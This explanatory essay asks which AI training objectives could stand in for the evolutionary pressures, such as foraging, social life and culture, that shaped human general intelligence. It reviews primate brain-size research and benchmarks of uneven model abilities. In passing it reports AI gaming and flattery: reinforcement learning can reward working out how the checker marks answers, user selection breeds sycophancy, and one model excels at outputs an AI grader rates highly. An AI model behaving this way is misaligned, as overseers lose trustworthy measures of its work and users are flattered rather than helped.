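# What training objectives could supply the pressures that shaped human general intelligence

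## The question, and how AI training differs from evolution

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a very wide range of tasks, including tasks that neither training nor evolution presented. Humans are the clearest example. Their ancestors evolved it through meeting other needs. They had to find food, rest, avoid death, compete, cooperate and raise children, and those who managed this better left more descendants. Companies make artificial intelligence (AI) systems chiefly by training them to predict text and complete tasks, and these systems do not need to eat or sleep. A training objective is the quantity that training adjusts a system to raise or lower. The question is which training objectives, if any, could do for AI what the need to survive and reproduce did for human ancestors.

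A forager who keeps misjudging where the tubers grow will starve and have no more children, so this one kind of error puts everything else she does at risk. When a language model, a program that learns to continue text, gives too low a probability to the next word, its score suffers only for that word. The training process changes the model's internal numbers very slightly and moves on to the next sentence.

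### An outer loop and an inner loop

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. An organism's success in leaving descendants is its fitness. A selection pressure is any feature of the environment that makes fitness differ between variants, such as a drought, a predator or a clever rival. The geneticist George Price put the arithmetic in one line. If offspring inherit a trait z perfectly, its average value changes over one generation by

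Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w is an individual's number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov(w, z) measures how far offspring and trait rise and fall together. If a trait has no bearing on the number of offspring, the covariance is near zero and selection leaves the trait where it was.

Evolution is a slow search over genomes, and each life contributes little more to it than a count of descendants. Learning within a lifetime is much faster. A forager learns in an afternoon that a certain berry makes her sick, and the lesson changes her brain but not the genes she passes on. Computer scientists call the slow search an outer loop and the learning within one lifetime an inner loop. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes an algorithm with the same structure. Its outer loop supplies a neural network's starting weights (the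 adjustable numbers inside it), and its inner loop trains the network on a task for several steps. The algorithm then discards the trained weights and keeps only a measure of how the starting weights affected the final result. Over many rounds, it finds starting weights from which the network learns well.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point about people in an October 2025 conversation with Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel argued that everything evolution passes on has to fit into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, so what people inherit is closer to a method of learning than to a body of knowledge.

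Learning can also steer evolution, the outer loop. In the Baldwin effect, animals at first have to learn a useful behaviour in every generation. Selection then favours those that need to learn less of it, until much of it is innate. This makes lifetime learning faster and more reliable but less flexible, according to *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021). Researchers disagree about whether training a language model is more like evolution or lifetime learning.

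### How companies make today's models

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model receives human text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Gradient descent then adjusts each of the model's billions of weights in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Pretraining therefore rewards accurate prediction of what people wrote, including their errors and posturing. Karpathy considers this the main difference between models and animals. In the same podcast conversation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) excerpted, he described today's models as "ghosts or spirits" because their training imitates humans and the data humans put on the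 internet, whereas brains came from evolution.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Companies rely on tasks whose results a program can mark as right or wrong, such as writing a proof or a piece of code. Strictly, this stage rewards getting a good mark. That usually requires solving the problem, but working out how the program checks answers can help too.

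Users and the market then shape the model further. Companies show different versions of a model to different groups of users, compare how many people come back each day, and keep the version that does better. This rewards models that users like. This part of the process works most like natural selection, because it keeps some variants and drops others.

### Objective, environment and optimiser

Arguments about what AI training lacks often fail to distinguish between the objective, the environment and the optimiser. The objective defines what counts as doing better. The environment is the world, data or set of tasks that the learner learns from. The optimiser is the procedure that changes the learner in response to how well it does.

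| Process | Objective | Environment | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Descendants left (nobody chose this) | The physical world, other species, other people | Mutation and unequal reproduction, over generations |
| Pretraining | Low prediction error | Human text | Gradient descent |
| Reinforcement learning | High reward | Sets of tasks, often checkable | Weight changes that make rewarded steps more likely |
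| Selection by users | Use and approval | The public and rival products | Companies keeping or dropping versions |

A small experiment shows how easy it is to attribute a model's failure to the wrong cause. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model's only training objective was to predict the next symbol. It solved 99.9% of 3,000 randomly scrambled boards, nearly always with the exact moves of the algorithm it had imitated. But it failed on a board one move from completion and on a board that was already complete, in each case assigning more than 97% probability to its first wrong move.

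The failure came from the environment, because the training data held almost no easy boards. Random scrambling rarely produces them, and only about one in three million scrambled boards lies within 20 moves of the solution. Adding a few thousand easy boards would probably have fixed the failure without changing the objective or the optimiser, so the failure alone does not show that predicting symbols cannot teach a system what the puzzle is about.

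### Karpathy's two lists

Karpathy's November 2025 post *The space of minds* is the best-known short comparison of the pressures on animals and on language models. His list for animals starts with a continuous, embodied self that has to protect itself in a dangerous world and maintain homeostasis, which means keeping internal quantities such as energy and temperature within the range it needs to function. Animals also have innate drives, which make some states rewarding or aversive without prior learning. Karpathy names power, status, dominance and reproduction, along with fear, anger and disgust, which he treats as ready-made rules for survival. Animals are also social, and he thinks they devote a huge share of their mental effort to reading other minds, bonding and keeping track of friends and enemies. The last items are curiosity, fun and play, which tune how much an animal explores rather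 than exploiting what it already knows.

Karpathy's list for language models follows the stages of training. Most of the information that shapes a model comes from imitating human text, which teaches it to mimic any kind of writing in its data. Reinforcement learning adds a habit of guessing what the task is and how to collect its reward. Selection by users adds sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Karpathy grants that brains and language models also differ in their materials and learning algorithms, but he thinks the objective matters most because it determines where each kind of intelligence ends up in the long run.

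The last item on the list bears most directly on general intelligence. Karpathy argues that animals face many tasks at once, as well as adversaries, in a world where "failing at any task means death", which pushes them towards broad competence. For a language model, failing at a task is not fatal, so its abilities are uneven. He gives the example that models could not reliably count the letter r in "strawberry".

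A single low success rate reduces the product of several rates far more than it reduces their average. Suppose a forager faces ten dangers and survives each with probability 0.99. Her chance of surviving them all is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. If her chance of surviving one of them drops to 0.10, her overall chance falls to about 0.09. If a language model has the same success rates on ten equally weighted kinds of task, the same drop on one of them lowers its average only from 0.99 to about 0.90.

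Still, "any task" is too strong. Foragers shared food, so one bad day was rarely fatal, and selection acted only on abilities that affected survival or reproduction. Most people cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, and their ancestors did not need to do so to survive. Human abilities are uneven too. They look more even than they are partly because humans choose the tasks used to judge them.

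### How uneven the models are in late 2026

Counting the letters in "strawberry" was never a clean example, because a model does not receive letters. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, receives the word as two or more chunks, called tokens, which change with capitals, spaces and punctuation. Sixteen variants of the word use 22 different tokens, and a model has to learn the spelling behind each one. When Rabe and colleagues built spelling into the tokens of a small model, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4% without changing the training objective. They report that by January 2026 many models had improved on the original question, but recent ones still made mistakes on small variants of it.

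Language models also hold some information about spelling. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 open models of up to 14 billion weights and found that all of them store a word's first and last letters with the word. A word's length becomes readable only after a question about it, and the extra signal that such questions produce grows with the size of the model. The most recent widely shared failure, a September 2026 video of ChatGPT's voice mode insisting that "seventeen" has three e's, is weak evidence about the leading systems. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's reply that the voice mode was running an older model.

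Karpathy has since used a better example. In a 2026 talk, he pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a 100,000-line codebase and find unknown security flaws, yet would tell someone 50 metres from a car wash to walk there without the car (Podcast Alpha, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0, Jagged Intelligence*). Tokens don't explain this mistake. Dubach's summary of the talk, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, attributes it to reinforcement learning's need for rewards a program can verify, which are available for code and mathematics but mostly not for everyday sense.

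Broader tests show the same kind of gap. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested 25 models on 522 image and video questions that an attentive adult can answer without special knowledge. People got 93.1% right, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. One question is whether two more books would fit on a library shelf shown in a picture. They would, but three leading models said no on every attempt, according to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026).

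Social understanding was the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models, as one would expect from Karpathy's lists. But the result fits his lists less closely than it seems, because people also did slightly worse on the social questions than on most others, and much of the gap may come from the models' poor visual perception. When Guo and colleagues sorted the models' errors, 53% were failures to see something visible in the picture and only 5% were failures of reasoning.

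Gaps like these have also been closing fast. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model read 13.3% of analogue clocks correctly in September 2025 and 66.7% a year later, compared with 89.1% for people. In a test by the research group Epoch AI that asks models to spot mistakes in half-built IKEA furniture, the top score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, according to *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* (IT之家). Models lag further behind in physical work. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered it through a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. The robot's control software may have caused some of the laundry failures.

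In a December 2025 review quoted by hsu.cy (2025), Karpathy explains the progress by saying that companies build training environments close to the benchmarks, and models develop narrow new abilities that cover them. If he is right, training does put pressure on models, but only in areas where somebody has built a test. The newest models are consistent with this. Mowshowitz, reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), found that it solves extremely hard problems, struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

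Researchers disagree about whether enough patches would add up to general intelligence. Some think a single reward is enough if the learner pursues it in a rich enough world. Others expect training on human text and then on checkable tasks to be enough, with no counterpart to hunger or death. Another group favors open-ended worlds with other agents, where each agent's improvement makes the problem harder for its competitors. Others think an AI will need built-in drives, as animals have hunger, fear and curiosity.

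## What made human ancestors intelligent

All of these views draw on the human case, but researchers still disagree about what happened. Over about four million years, brains in the human lineage tripled in size. A modern brain is about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of their energy, and *Collective action and the collaborative brain* lists difficult births, extra years of parental care and some mental illnesses among its other drawbacks. Most animals survive without one like it. Horseshoe crabs, for example, have lasted more than 450 million years with little change (Klotz, 2026, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*). An explanation of human intelligence therefore has to include something unusual in the lives of human ancestors.

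Human ancestors could have evolved bigger brains because thinking became more useful, or because the energy a bigger brain needs became easier to get. If thinking became more useful because it helped solve hard problems, an AI designer can try to build similar problems into training. If a better diet merely supplied the extra energy, the nearest equivalent is cheaper computing, which doesn't need to be part of a training environment.

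### Food, tools and climate

Ecological accounts start with food that is hard to get. Leaves are easy to find, but fruit ripens in scattered patches, nuts have shells and tubers lie underground. An animal eats better if it remembers where and when to look and works out how to get at what it finds. In 1977 the anthropologists Sue Parker and Kathleen Gibson traced tool use in great apes and capuchin monkeys to this kind of feeding. Hands matter too, because an animal can't use its idea for a digging stick unless it can make and hold one.

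The palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts argued that East Africa's repeated swings between wet and dry favoured animals that could cope with many habitats over animals that suited one. Of the ecological ideas, this comes closest to explaining why intelligence became general, because no fixed set of skills would have kept working. The evidence for it is not strong, though. Skull capacity in human ancestors correlates with variable and harsh climates, but according to *Collective action and the collaborative brain* it correlates much more closely with population density, which suggests that other people mattered more than climate.

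Cooking is the clearest case of a change that helped supply the energy for a larger brain. WGBH's *What gave some primates bigger brains* (2017) gives the common view that cooked meat provided extra energy for brain growth. Klotz summarises the related expensive-tissue hypothesis, that richer food allowed a smaller gut and the energy saved went to the brain. But hunting and cooking also take skill. The anthropologist Alex DeCasien and her colleagues suggest in TheScienceBreaker that selection for such technical skills may have come first, with complex social skills building on them later.

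The main difficulty for all these accounts is that many other animals also have to find patchy food or get it out of shells, but did not evolve human-level intelligence. Capuchins, for example, crack nuts.

### Rivals and allies

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that apes are more intelligent than their daily search for food seems to require, and that their hardest problems come from dealing with one another. Rivals can adapt to what a chimpanzee does, unlike the nuts it learns to crack. For example, a rival that loses a fight may return with an ally. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the competitive side of this idea under the name Machiavellian intelligence. An animal can gain by deceiving others until they learn to see through the trick, and then it can gain from a better one. Byrne and Nadia Corp later found that primates with a larger neocortex, the brain's outer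 layer, deceive each other more often.

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar stressed how much work it takes to keep track of relationships in a group. A group of n animals contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of 10 has 45 relationships to follow and a group of 50 has 1,225. In 1992 he compared 38 genera of primates and found that those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. The share of fruit in their diet was not related to relative neocortex size. This became the best-known evidence for the social brain hypothesis, the view that primates evolved large brains to handle social life.

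Cooperation is also mentally demanding. Hunters who surround an animal have to anticipate each other's moves. A group that shares meat by agreed rules needs members who notice cheating, and cheats have to consider who might be watching.

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, list four mechanisms that researchers have modelled separately under the "social brain" label: arms races between cooperators and deceivers, the difficulty of coordinating a large group, cooperation against other groups and against nature, and competition among males for mates. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. They also note that Dunbar's link between brain size and group size does not hold outside the primates. Even among primates, the causation could run the other way, with large brains making large groups possible.

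### Testing diet against group size

In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) repeated the comparison with more than 140 species. Earlier studies had used at most 43, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*. DeCasien recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that she started with mating systems, not diet, and found two published studies that contradicted each other. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other found them in species in which both sexes have several mates. Both were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis.

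Her team sorted the species by diet, group size, social system and mating system. They then corrected for body size and shared ancestry, because closely related species tend to resemble each other and so don't count as independent evidence. Diet predicted brain size, but none of the social measures did. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters, according to IBTimes UK's *What primates eat predicts how big their brains will be*.

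In *Why are primates big-brained?* (2017), DeCasien argues that fruit-eating primates have larger brains than leaf-eating ones because fruit is scattered and often hard to extract, so eating it takes more flexible thinking. But fruit also provides more energy than leaves, and she accepts that this could have helped to fuel a large brain. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, and only the first describes a pressure towards intelligence.

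Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) got a different answer, as the title *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* announces. Their objection was to the usual statistical method, which assumes that a species adapts to a new way of life at once. A lineage that took up leaf-eating recently then counts the same as one that has eaten leaves for 20 million years. They used a model in which brain size moves gradually towards a target:

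dy = −α(y − θ)dt + b dx + σ dB

Here y is the logarithm of brain volume, θ is the best value of y given the species' diet and social life, and α sets how fast the species approaches θ. The term b dx adds the direct effect of a change in body size, and σ dB adds random change. On average, a species covers half the distance to θ in time ln 2/α.

The best version of this model, fitted to 128 species, included strict leaf-eating, mating system and group size. Species with more complex social lives had larger brains. The diet effect came from strict leaf-eaters, which had smaller brains, and Grabowski and colleagues attribute this to the energy needed to digest leaves. If they are right, much of DeCasien's result reflects the energy budget and has little to do with how hard it is to find fruit. Together, the three factors explained 31% of the variation in brain size left after accounting for body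 size. Since body size accounts for about 80% of the total variation, the three factors explain about 6% of it.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) combined 44 published analyses. It found that sociality and cooperation were associated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet was associated with brain size relative to body size. So Dunbar and DeCasien could both have found real patterns. *Why big brains?* finds links to both diet and sociality in primates, but evidence for ecology in carnivores.

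Comparing more species won't settle what enlarged human brains. Humans are one lineage, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that whatever enlarged the brains of other primates need not have enlarged ours. They also repeat that correlations between brain size and group size or changeable environments don't show which caused which. If brains grew for some other reason and then let animals live in bigger groups or more changeable places, the correlations would look the same.

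### A model of the energy budget

Another approach is to simulate the growth and evolution of a brain and see which conditions give a human-sized one. González-Forero and Gardner (2018) did this in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. Their model follows a female who divides her energy at each age between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Brain tissue costs what it costs in real people. Some of that energy goes on learning and remembering skills, and the skills bring in more energy. Her resting energy budget is proportional to

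e · m^β

where m is her body mass, β is a fixed exponent and e, between 0 and 1, is how efficiently she gets energy from the world.

In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a female faces four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. They varied the proportions of the four, let the growth schedule evolve, and compared the resulting adult with a real one. The best match had 60% of challenges alone against nature, 30% with a partner against nature, 10% between pairs, and none between individuals.

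These percentages describe how the simulated female divides her effort, not how much each kind of challenge contributed to the human brain. In the best-fitting scenario, only the solitary ecological challenges enlarge the brain. Cooperation shrinks it, because an individual can rely on a partner's skill instead of her own, and brains use a lot of energy. The model's Neanderthals got their larger brains by facing 80% of their challenges alone.

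Rivalry between individuals can enlarge the brain in the model, but it leaves the body too small. When competition is frequent, arms races can collapse. Clever rivals make energy so hard to get that growing a large brain is no longer worthwhile, and the simulated females reproduce early instead. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) explains the contrast by noting that a gain in skill against nature lasts because nature doesn't improve in response, while rivals may cancel a gain made against them. AI researchers who train agents against each other rely on the same arms race, but their agents don't have to obtain the energy to grow a bigger brain.

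The 60–30–10 result's close match to adult brain mass and adult body mass is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search adjusted three numbers to match those two. The model has four proportions, but they must add up to one, so only three can vary freely. The model also gets the timing of childhood, adolescence and adulthood about right, which is better evidence, although the modellers had set several other values by hand to fit human growth. Skill matters in the model only through energy, so a person who uses her intelligence to win allies gains nothing unless they help her get food.

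In later work, González-Forero (2024) made the model evolve step by step. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* recovers the adult brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage, and reaches an odd conclusion about the cause. The average brain size b at a given age changes over evolutionary time τ according to

db/dτ = ι Σ_j L_j s_j

where s_j is the strength of selection for mature egg follicles at age j, L_j measures how far inherited differences in brain size and follicle count go together, and ι reflects the supply of mutations. As in the Price equation, no covariance means no change. The only trait under direct selection is the number of follicles, and the brain grows because it is correlated with them. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain's size a by-product of selection for fertility.

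The model holds the chance of survival constant and makes fertility depend only on follicles, so its assumptions rule out direct selection on brain size. Bigger brains still supported skills that brought in energy, which could go into follicles. In early stages of the simulation, the total effect of a larger brain on fitness was usually positive. An AI counterpart would be a reward that doesn't measure intelligence but that a learner can raise only by acquiring skills.

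González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also compared the simulated history with fossils. The path to *Homo sapiens* fits fairly well. The Neanderthal path reaches full size much too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before settling. In the model, early species get most of their food cooperatively and later ones get it mostly alone, which is hard to reconcile with how chimpanzees feed.

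In every version of the model, a human-sized brain evolves only if ecological problems are hard and learning more skills keeps bringing benefits. If the first few skills bring most of the benefit and the twentieth brings almost none, brains stay small. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have kept the benefits of learning high, because a skilled forager surrounded by other skilled foragers always has something left to learn. Their model doesn't include culture, though, so it doesn't test this interpretation.

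### Learning from others

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who has made the fullest case for culture, argues that humans survive on know-how that built up over generations and that no individual could work out alone. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills wasted away in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. Both men presumably had normal human brains, but they didn't know the Yandruwandha method.

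On this account, useful knowledge in the group makes it worth having a brain that can absorb it. Better learners then preserve more knowledge and add to it, which makes an even better brain worthwhile. Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated this loop. They began with 50 groups of ten individuals, each of whom inherits a brain size b and a tendency to learn either alone or from others. Knowledge, a, can never exceed b. An individual learning alone ends up on average with ζb, where ζ is how well lone learning works, while one who copies somebody else gets τ times that person's knowledge, where τ is how accurately knowledge passes on. The chance of dying before reproducing is

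(b²/10,000) · e^(−λa/b)

so brains are costly and knowledge offsets the cost. An empty brain of size 50 brings a 25% chance of death. If the same brain is full, the chance falls to about 9% when λ is 1 and about 3% when λ is 2. The number λ stands for how well knowledge pays in a given environment.

Each simulation ran for 200,000 generations, equivalent to 5 to 6 million years for humans. In most populations, individuals ended up learning mainly on their own. A few populations developed cumulative culture, which Muthukrishna and colleagues count as present only if an average individual would have less than a 0.1% chance of working out the group's average knowledge alone.

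Accurate copying mattered most. If each generation keeps 75% of what the last one knew and adds nothing, about 6% is left after ten generations. At 99%, about 90% is left. In the simulations, some learners end up by luck with more knowledge than their teacher had, and others then copy them, but knowledge grows only if little is lost in copying. For this growth to take off, copying accuracy (τ) had to be close to 1 in populations that began with lone learners, while 0.85 was enough in those that began with social learners. The starting point matters because copying is useless until someone knows something worth copying. Lone learners have to build up that first stock of knowledge, so in the model a cultural species needed ancestors who were clever, but not so clever that learning alone remained the better choice.

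Muthukrishna and colleagues then compared their simulated species with real primates. Brain size and group size had a correlation of 0.72 among simulated species that learn mostly from others and 0.42 among those that learn mostly alone, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in primates. This difference could explain why the link is clear in primates and missing in hoofed animals. Brain size and social learning also had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.69 in primates, but this match adds little to the first because the two measures are nearly the same. To imitate field counts, the modellers multiplied each species' tendency to learn from others by its group size, and the result had a correlation of 0.98 with group size among the social learners. The model poorly matched the correlation between brain size and the length of the juvenile period, which was 0.17 in the model and 0.61 in primates.

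Both models tie brain growth to the benefits of knowledge or skill, though they describe the favorable environment differently. In González-Forero's model, brains grow when nature is difficult, but only if skill is beneficial. In the model by Muthukrishna and colleagues, brains grow when the environment is rich, meaning that a little knowledge brings a large benefit. Learning can have little benefit when the world is so easy that nobody needs to learn, or so harsh that learning doesn't help.

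### Courtship and childhood

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that some human abilities evolved as displays to attract mates. Wit, music and storytelling are hard to fake, so they work like a peacock's tail, and people who preferred clever partners had clever children who inherited the preference. This would explain abilities that seem to go far beyond what survival requires. One objection is that men and women are about equally intelligent, whereas only male peafowl have the showy tail. Miller answers that in humans both sexes are selective about their mates.

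Simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest a limit on this sort of selection. When the most knowledgeable individuals had nearly all the children, brains grew quickly at first, but the population soon became too uniform, got stuck relying on individual learning, and often died out. Cumulative culture was most likely when knowledge gave only a slight advantage in having children, as it might where most people form couples.

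A long childhood may be as important as any of these. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues argued in 2000 that large brains, long lives and long childhoods evolved together as human ancestors turned to nutrient-rich foods that take years to learn how to get. Forager children eat more food than they provide until about their late teens, and hunters do best in their thirties or later, well after they reach full strength. Spending so long learning is worthwhile only if others feed the learner and the learner then lives long enough to use the skill. *Why big brains?* supports part of this argument, finding that longer development and longer lives seem to compensate for the demands of a larger brain in both primates and carnivores.

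Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd suggested in 2016 that childcare was the pressure that selected for intelligence. A baby with a big head has to be born early, so it is helpless and needs intelligent parents. Intelligent parents need big brains, so their babies must be born even earlier. They found that primate species with more helpless infants tend to have more intelligent adults. This feedback loop would explain why one lineage became so much more intelligent than its relatives, but the evidence is another correlation across living species, and like the link with group size, it doesn't show which trait caused the other.

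### Brain size and general intelligence

Most of these tests use brain size as a rough substitute for intelligence because it can be estimated from fossil skulls. In the data that González-Forero and Gardner used, a Neanderthal brain weighed 1.44 kilograms and a modern human brain 1.31. Human brains also appear to have shrunk within the last 10,000 years, the period in which people invented writing and mathematics.

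Muthukrishna and colleagues cite a comparison of 36 species in which larger-brained animals were better at tracking food that an experimenter had moved and at reaching around a transparent barrier. Animals with more varied diets also did better, and brain size was not correlated with group size. However, these two tasks test far less than the ability to learn almost anything.

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence for general intelligence in other animals in 2017. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call a general factor. Burkart and her colleagues concluded that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with such a factor in other animals. They also warned that a statistical factor is not enough to establish general intelligence, especially in primates, and proposed further tests. A bold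 or hungry animal might do well on every task for reasons unrelated to thinking. Of the evolutionary theories, they found most support for the cultural one, in which young animals build up their skills with the help of others. If they are right, some generality existed long before humans, and we need to explain why it developed so much further in one lineage.

The two large models can't explain why human intelligence is general, because they assume that it is. Each represents ability as a single number, an amount of skill or knowledge that can be used for any purpose. The models can show when selection favors more ability. It is still unknown how selection for finding food or managing rivals led to minds that can also do algebra.

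### What training would have to include

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has listed conditions that may have steered human ancestors towards general intelligence, including large groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, the detection of people who break norms, dexterous fingers, speech and sharp senses. He worries that many of these may have had to occur together. He uses the term "hard-paths hypothesis" for the view that only rare environments readily lead a learner to general intelligence, and "easy-paths hypothesis" for the opposite view.

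The models give some support to the first view as an account of evolution. In Muthukrishna's model, take-off needs four or five conditions at once. In González-Forero's, a human-sized brain needs hard problems, lasting returns to learning and an ancestor with a large enough body. But some of these conditions were obstacles to getting started that a system trained on human writing doesn't face. It doesn't have to wait for lone learners to build up the first stock of knowledge, and childbirth doesn't limit its size.

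The table below roughly translates these conditions into training terms. The last column is inferred from the mechanisms, and no experiment has shown that any one row would be enough.

| Condition | How it may have favoured intelligence | What training would need |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered or hidden food | Memory, planning and tools brought in more to eat | A large world whose rewards take searching, remembering and several steps to reach |
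| Variable climate | Fixed habits stopped working | Surroundings and rules that keep changing, so that fast learning pays better than any one skill |
| Cooked meat | It helped to pay for a costly brain | Nothing in the environment; more computing does this job |
| Dexterous hands | People could turn an idea into a tool | Freedom to combine and reshape objects in ways the designer did not plan |
| Large groups | Each member had more relationships to follow | Many agents that persist, recognise each other and remember past dealings |
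| Rivalry and deception | Opponents kept getting cleverer | Opponents that also learn, at a cost low enough that competing still pays |
| Coordinated hunting | Success depended on anticipating partners | Tasks that no agent can finish alone, with little reward for leaving the thinking to others |
| Norm enforcement | Cheats lost allies, so people had to reason about rules and reputations | Shared rules, violations that are hard to spot, and agents able to punish them |
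| Teaching and cumulative culture | Learners started from what others had worked out | A store of knowledge that learners can copy accurately and gain by extending |
| Mate choice | Displays of wit or skill attracted partners | Judges who select for open-ended performance and are hard to fool, without letting one winner replace everyone else |
| Long childhood and parental care | Children could learn for years while adults fed them | A long period of exploration before performance counts; to copy the childcare spiral, agents that must raise less able ones |
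| Speech and sharp senses | More information reached each brain, from the world and from other people | Detailed input, and a language in which agents can pass on new ideas |

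## What hunger, rest and reproduction do, and whether a machine needs them

Most of the conditions that may have favoured intelligence worked through the needs of a body. Scattered fruit makes a good memory useful only to an animal that gets hungry, and a long childhood helps only an animal that starts life knowing little. A designer who copies these conditions therefore has to decide whether to copy the needs too. Some researchers think a machine without needs can't become generally competent. Others think it could become very competent and still not care about anything it did. Researchers can judge a machine's competence from what it can do, but they can learn little that way about whether it cares.

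### Hunger and pain

An animal can't learn from starving to death, but hunger makes a danger that may be weeks away unpleasant now, while the animal can still act. Pain does the same for injury. Both also change what the animal should do next. A starving monkey should risk going onto an exposed branch for a nut, while a well-fed one can ignore it. The animal has only one body, so it has to keep deciding whether hunger, thirst, fear or fatigue is most urgent.

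Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make this more exact in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. A terminal state is one in which an agent's actions no longer affect what happens next, and from which nobody resets it. An agent's health is its chance of getting through a given period without a terminal state becoming inevitable. Its vulnerability is how easily a disturbance reduces the futures still open to it. In these terms, hunger and pain are early signs of failing health.

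Terminal states in this sense hardly ever occur in training. When a simulated robot falls off a cliff, the program puts it back at the start. The robot can die ten thousand times and learn from every death, so it needs a warning less. Its designer can also add a small penalty for each step towards the edge. In pretraining, a language model gets a penalty after every token, so it doesn't need a signal like hunger to make up for long delays in feedback.

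A compute budget is the closest thing to hunger in a language model's training. A company can limit how many tokens the model uses on a problem, or slightly reduce the reward for long answers, so that the model has to use tokens sparingly. But running out of tokens only ends the task. Training usually has no counterpart to a body's reserves, which carry over from one activity to the next, rise and fall with the animal's choices, and change what it should want.

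### Sleep

A sleeping animal can't feed or watch for predators, so Tononi and Cirelli (2012), in *Time to Be SHY?*, infer that sleep must do something essential. But Hoel (2020), in *The Overfitted Brain*, notes that researchers still take seriously the idea that sleep merely keeps animals still at hours that don't suit them. He thinks sleep has several functions, one of which is cleaning. During deep sleep, fluid flushes waste out of the brain. Computers need maintenance too, but that maintenance doesn't affect what a model learns.

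Other explanations do concern learning. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, tended to fire together in sleep if they had fired together during the day. Many took this as a sign that the sleeping brain replays the day's events and so fixes them in memory. Hoel doubts that dreams do this, because the same firing appears in rats that are awake and resting, most of the firing sequences are new, and at most 1–2% of dream reports relate to specific memories. He also questions why replay would help, since recalling a memory tends to change it and the sleeping brain has nothing to check it against.

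A computer's records are exact, so it doesn't have that problem. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) traces methods that replay a program's stored experience back to 1992. One machine can train on the records while another keeps acting.

Tononi and Cirelli argue that we need sleep because learning strengthens more synapses, the connections between brain cells, than it weakens. Strong synapses use more energy, and if they all approached their maximum strength, the brain could no longer learn. In their account, the brain weakens all synapses during sleep while roughly keeping their proportions, so strengths of 10 and 5 might become 8 and 4. According to *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep*, this rescaling may also make signals clearer and prevent the runaway activity seen in epilepsy.

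Frank (2012), in *Erasing Synapses in Sleep*, grants that studies of fruit flies support the hypothesis, but he finds its mechanism mysterious and its function unknown. Hoel adds that keeping the proportions wouldn't preserve the brain's behaviour, because a neuron's output isn't proportional to its input. If a unit's output is 1/(1 + e^−x), for example, inputs of 4 and 2 give outputs of 0.98 and 0.88. Halving both inputs gives 0.88 and 0.73, so the ratio between the outputs rises from about 1.1 to 1.2.

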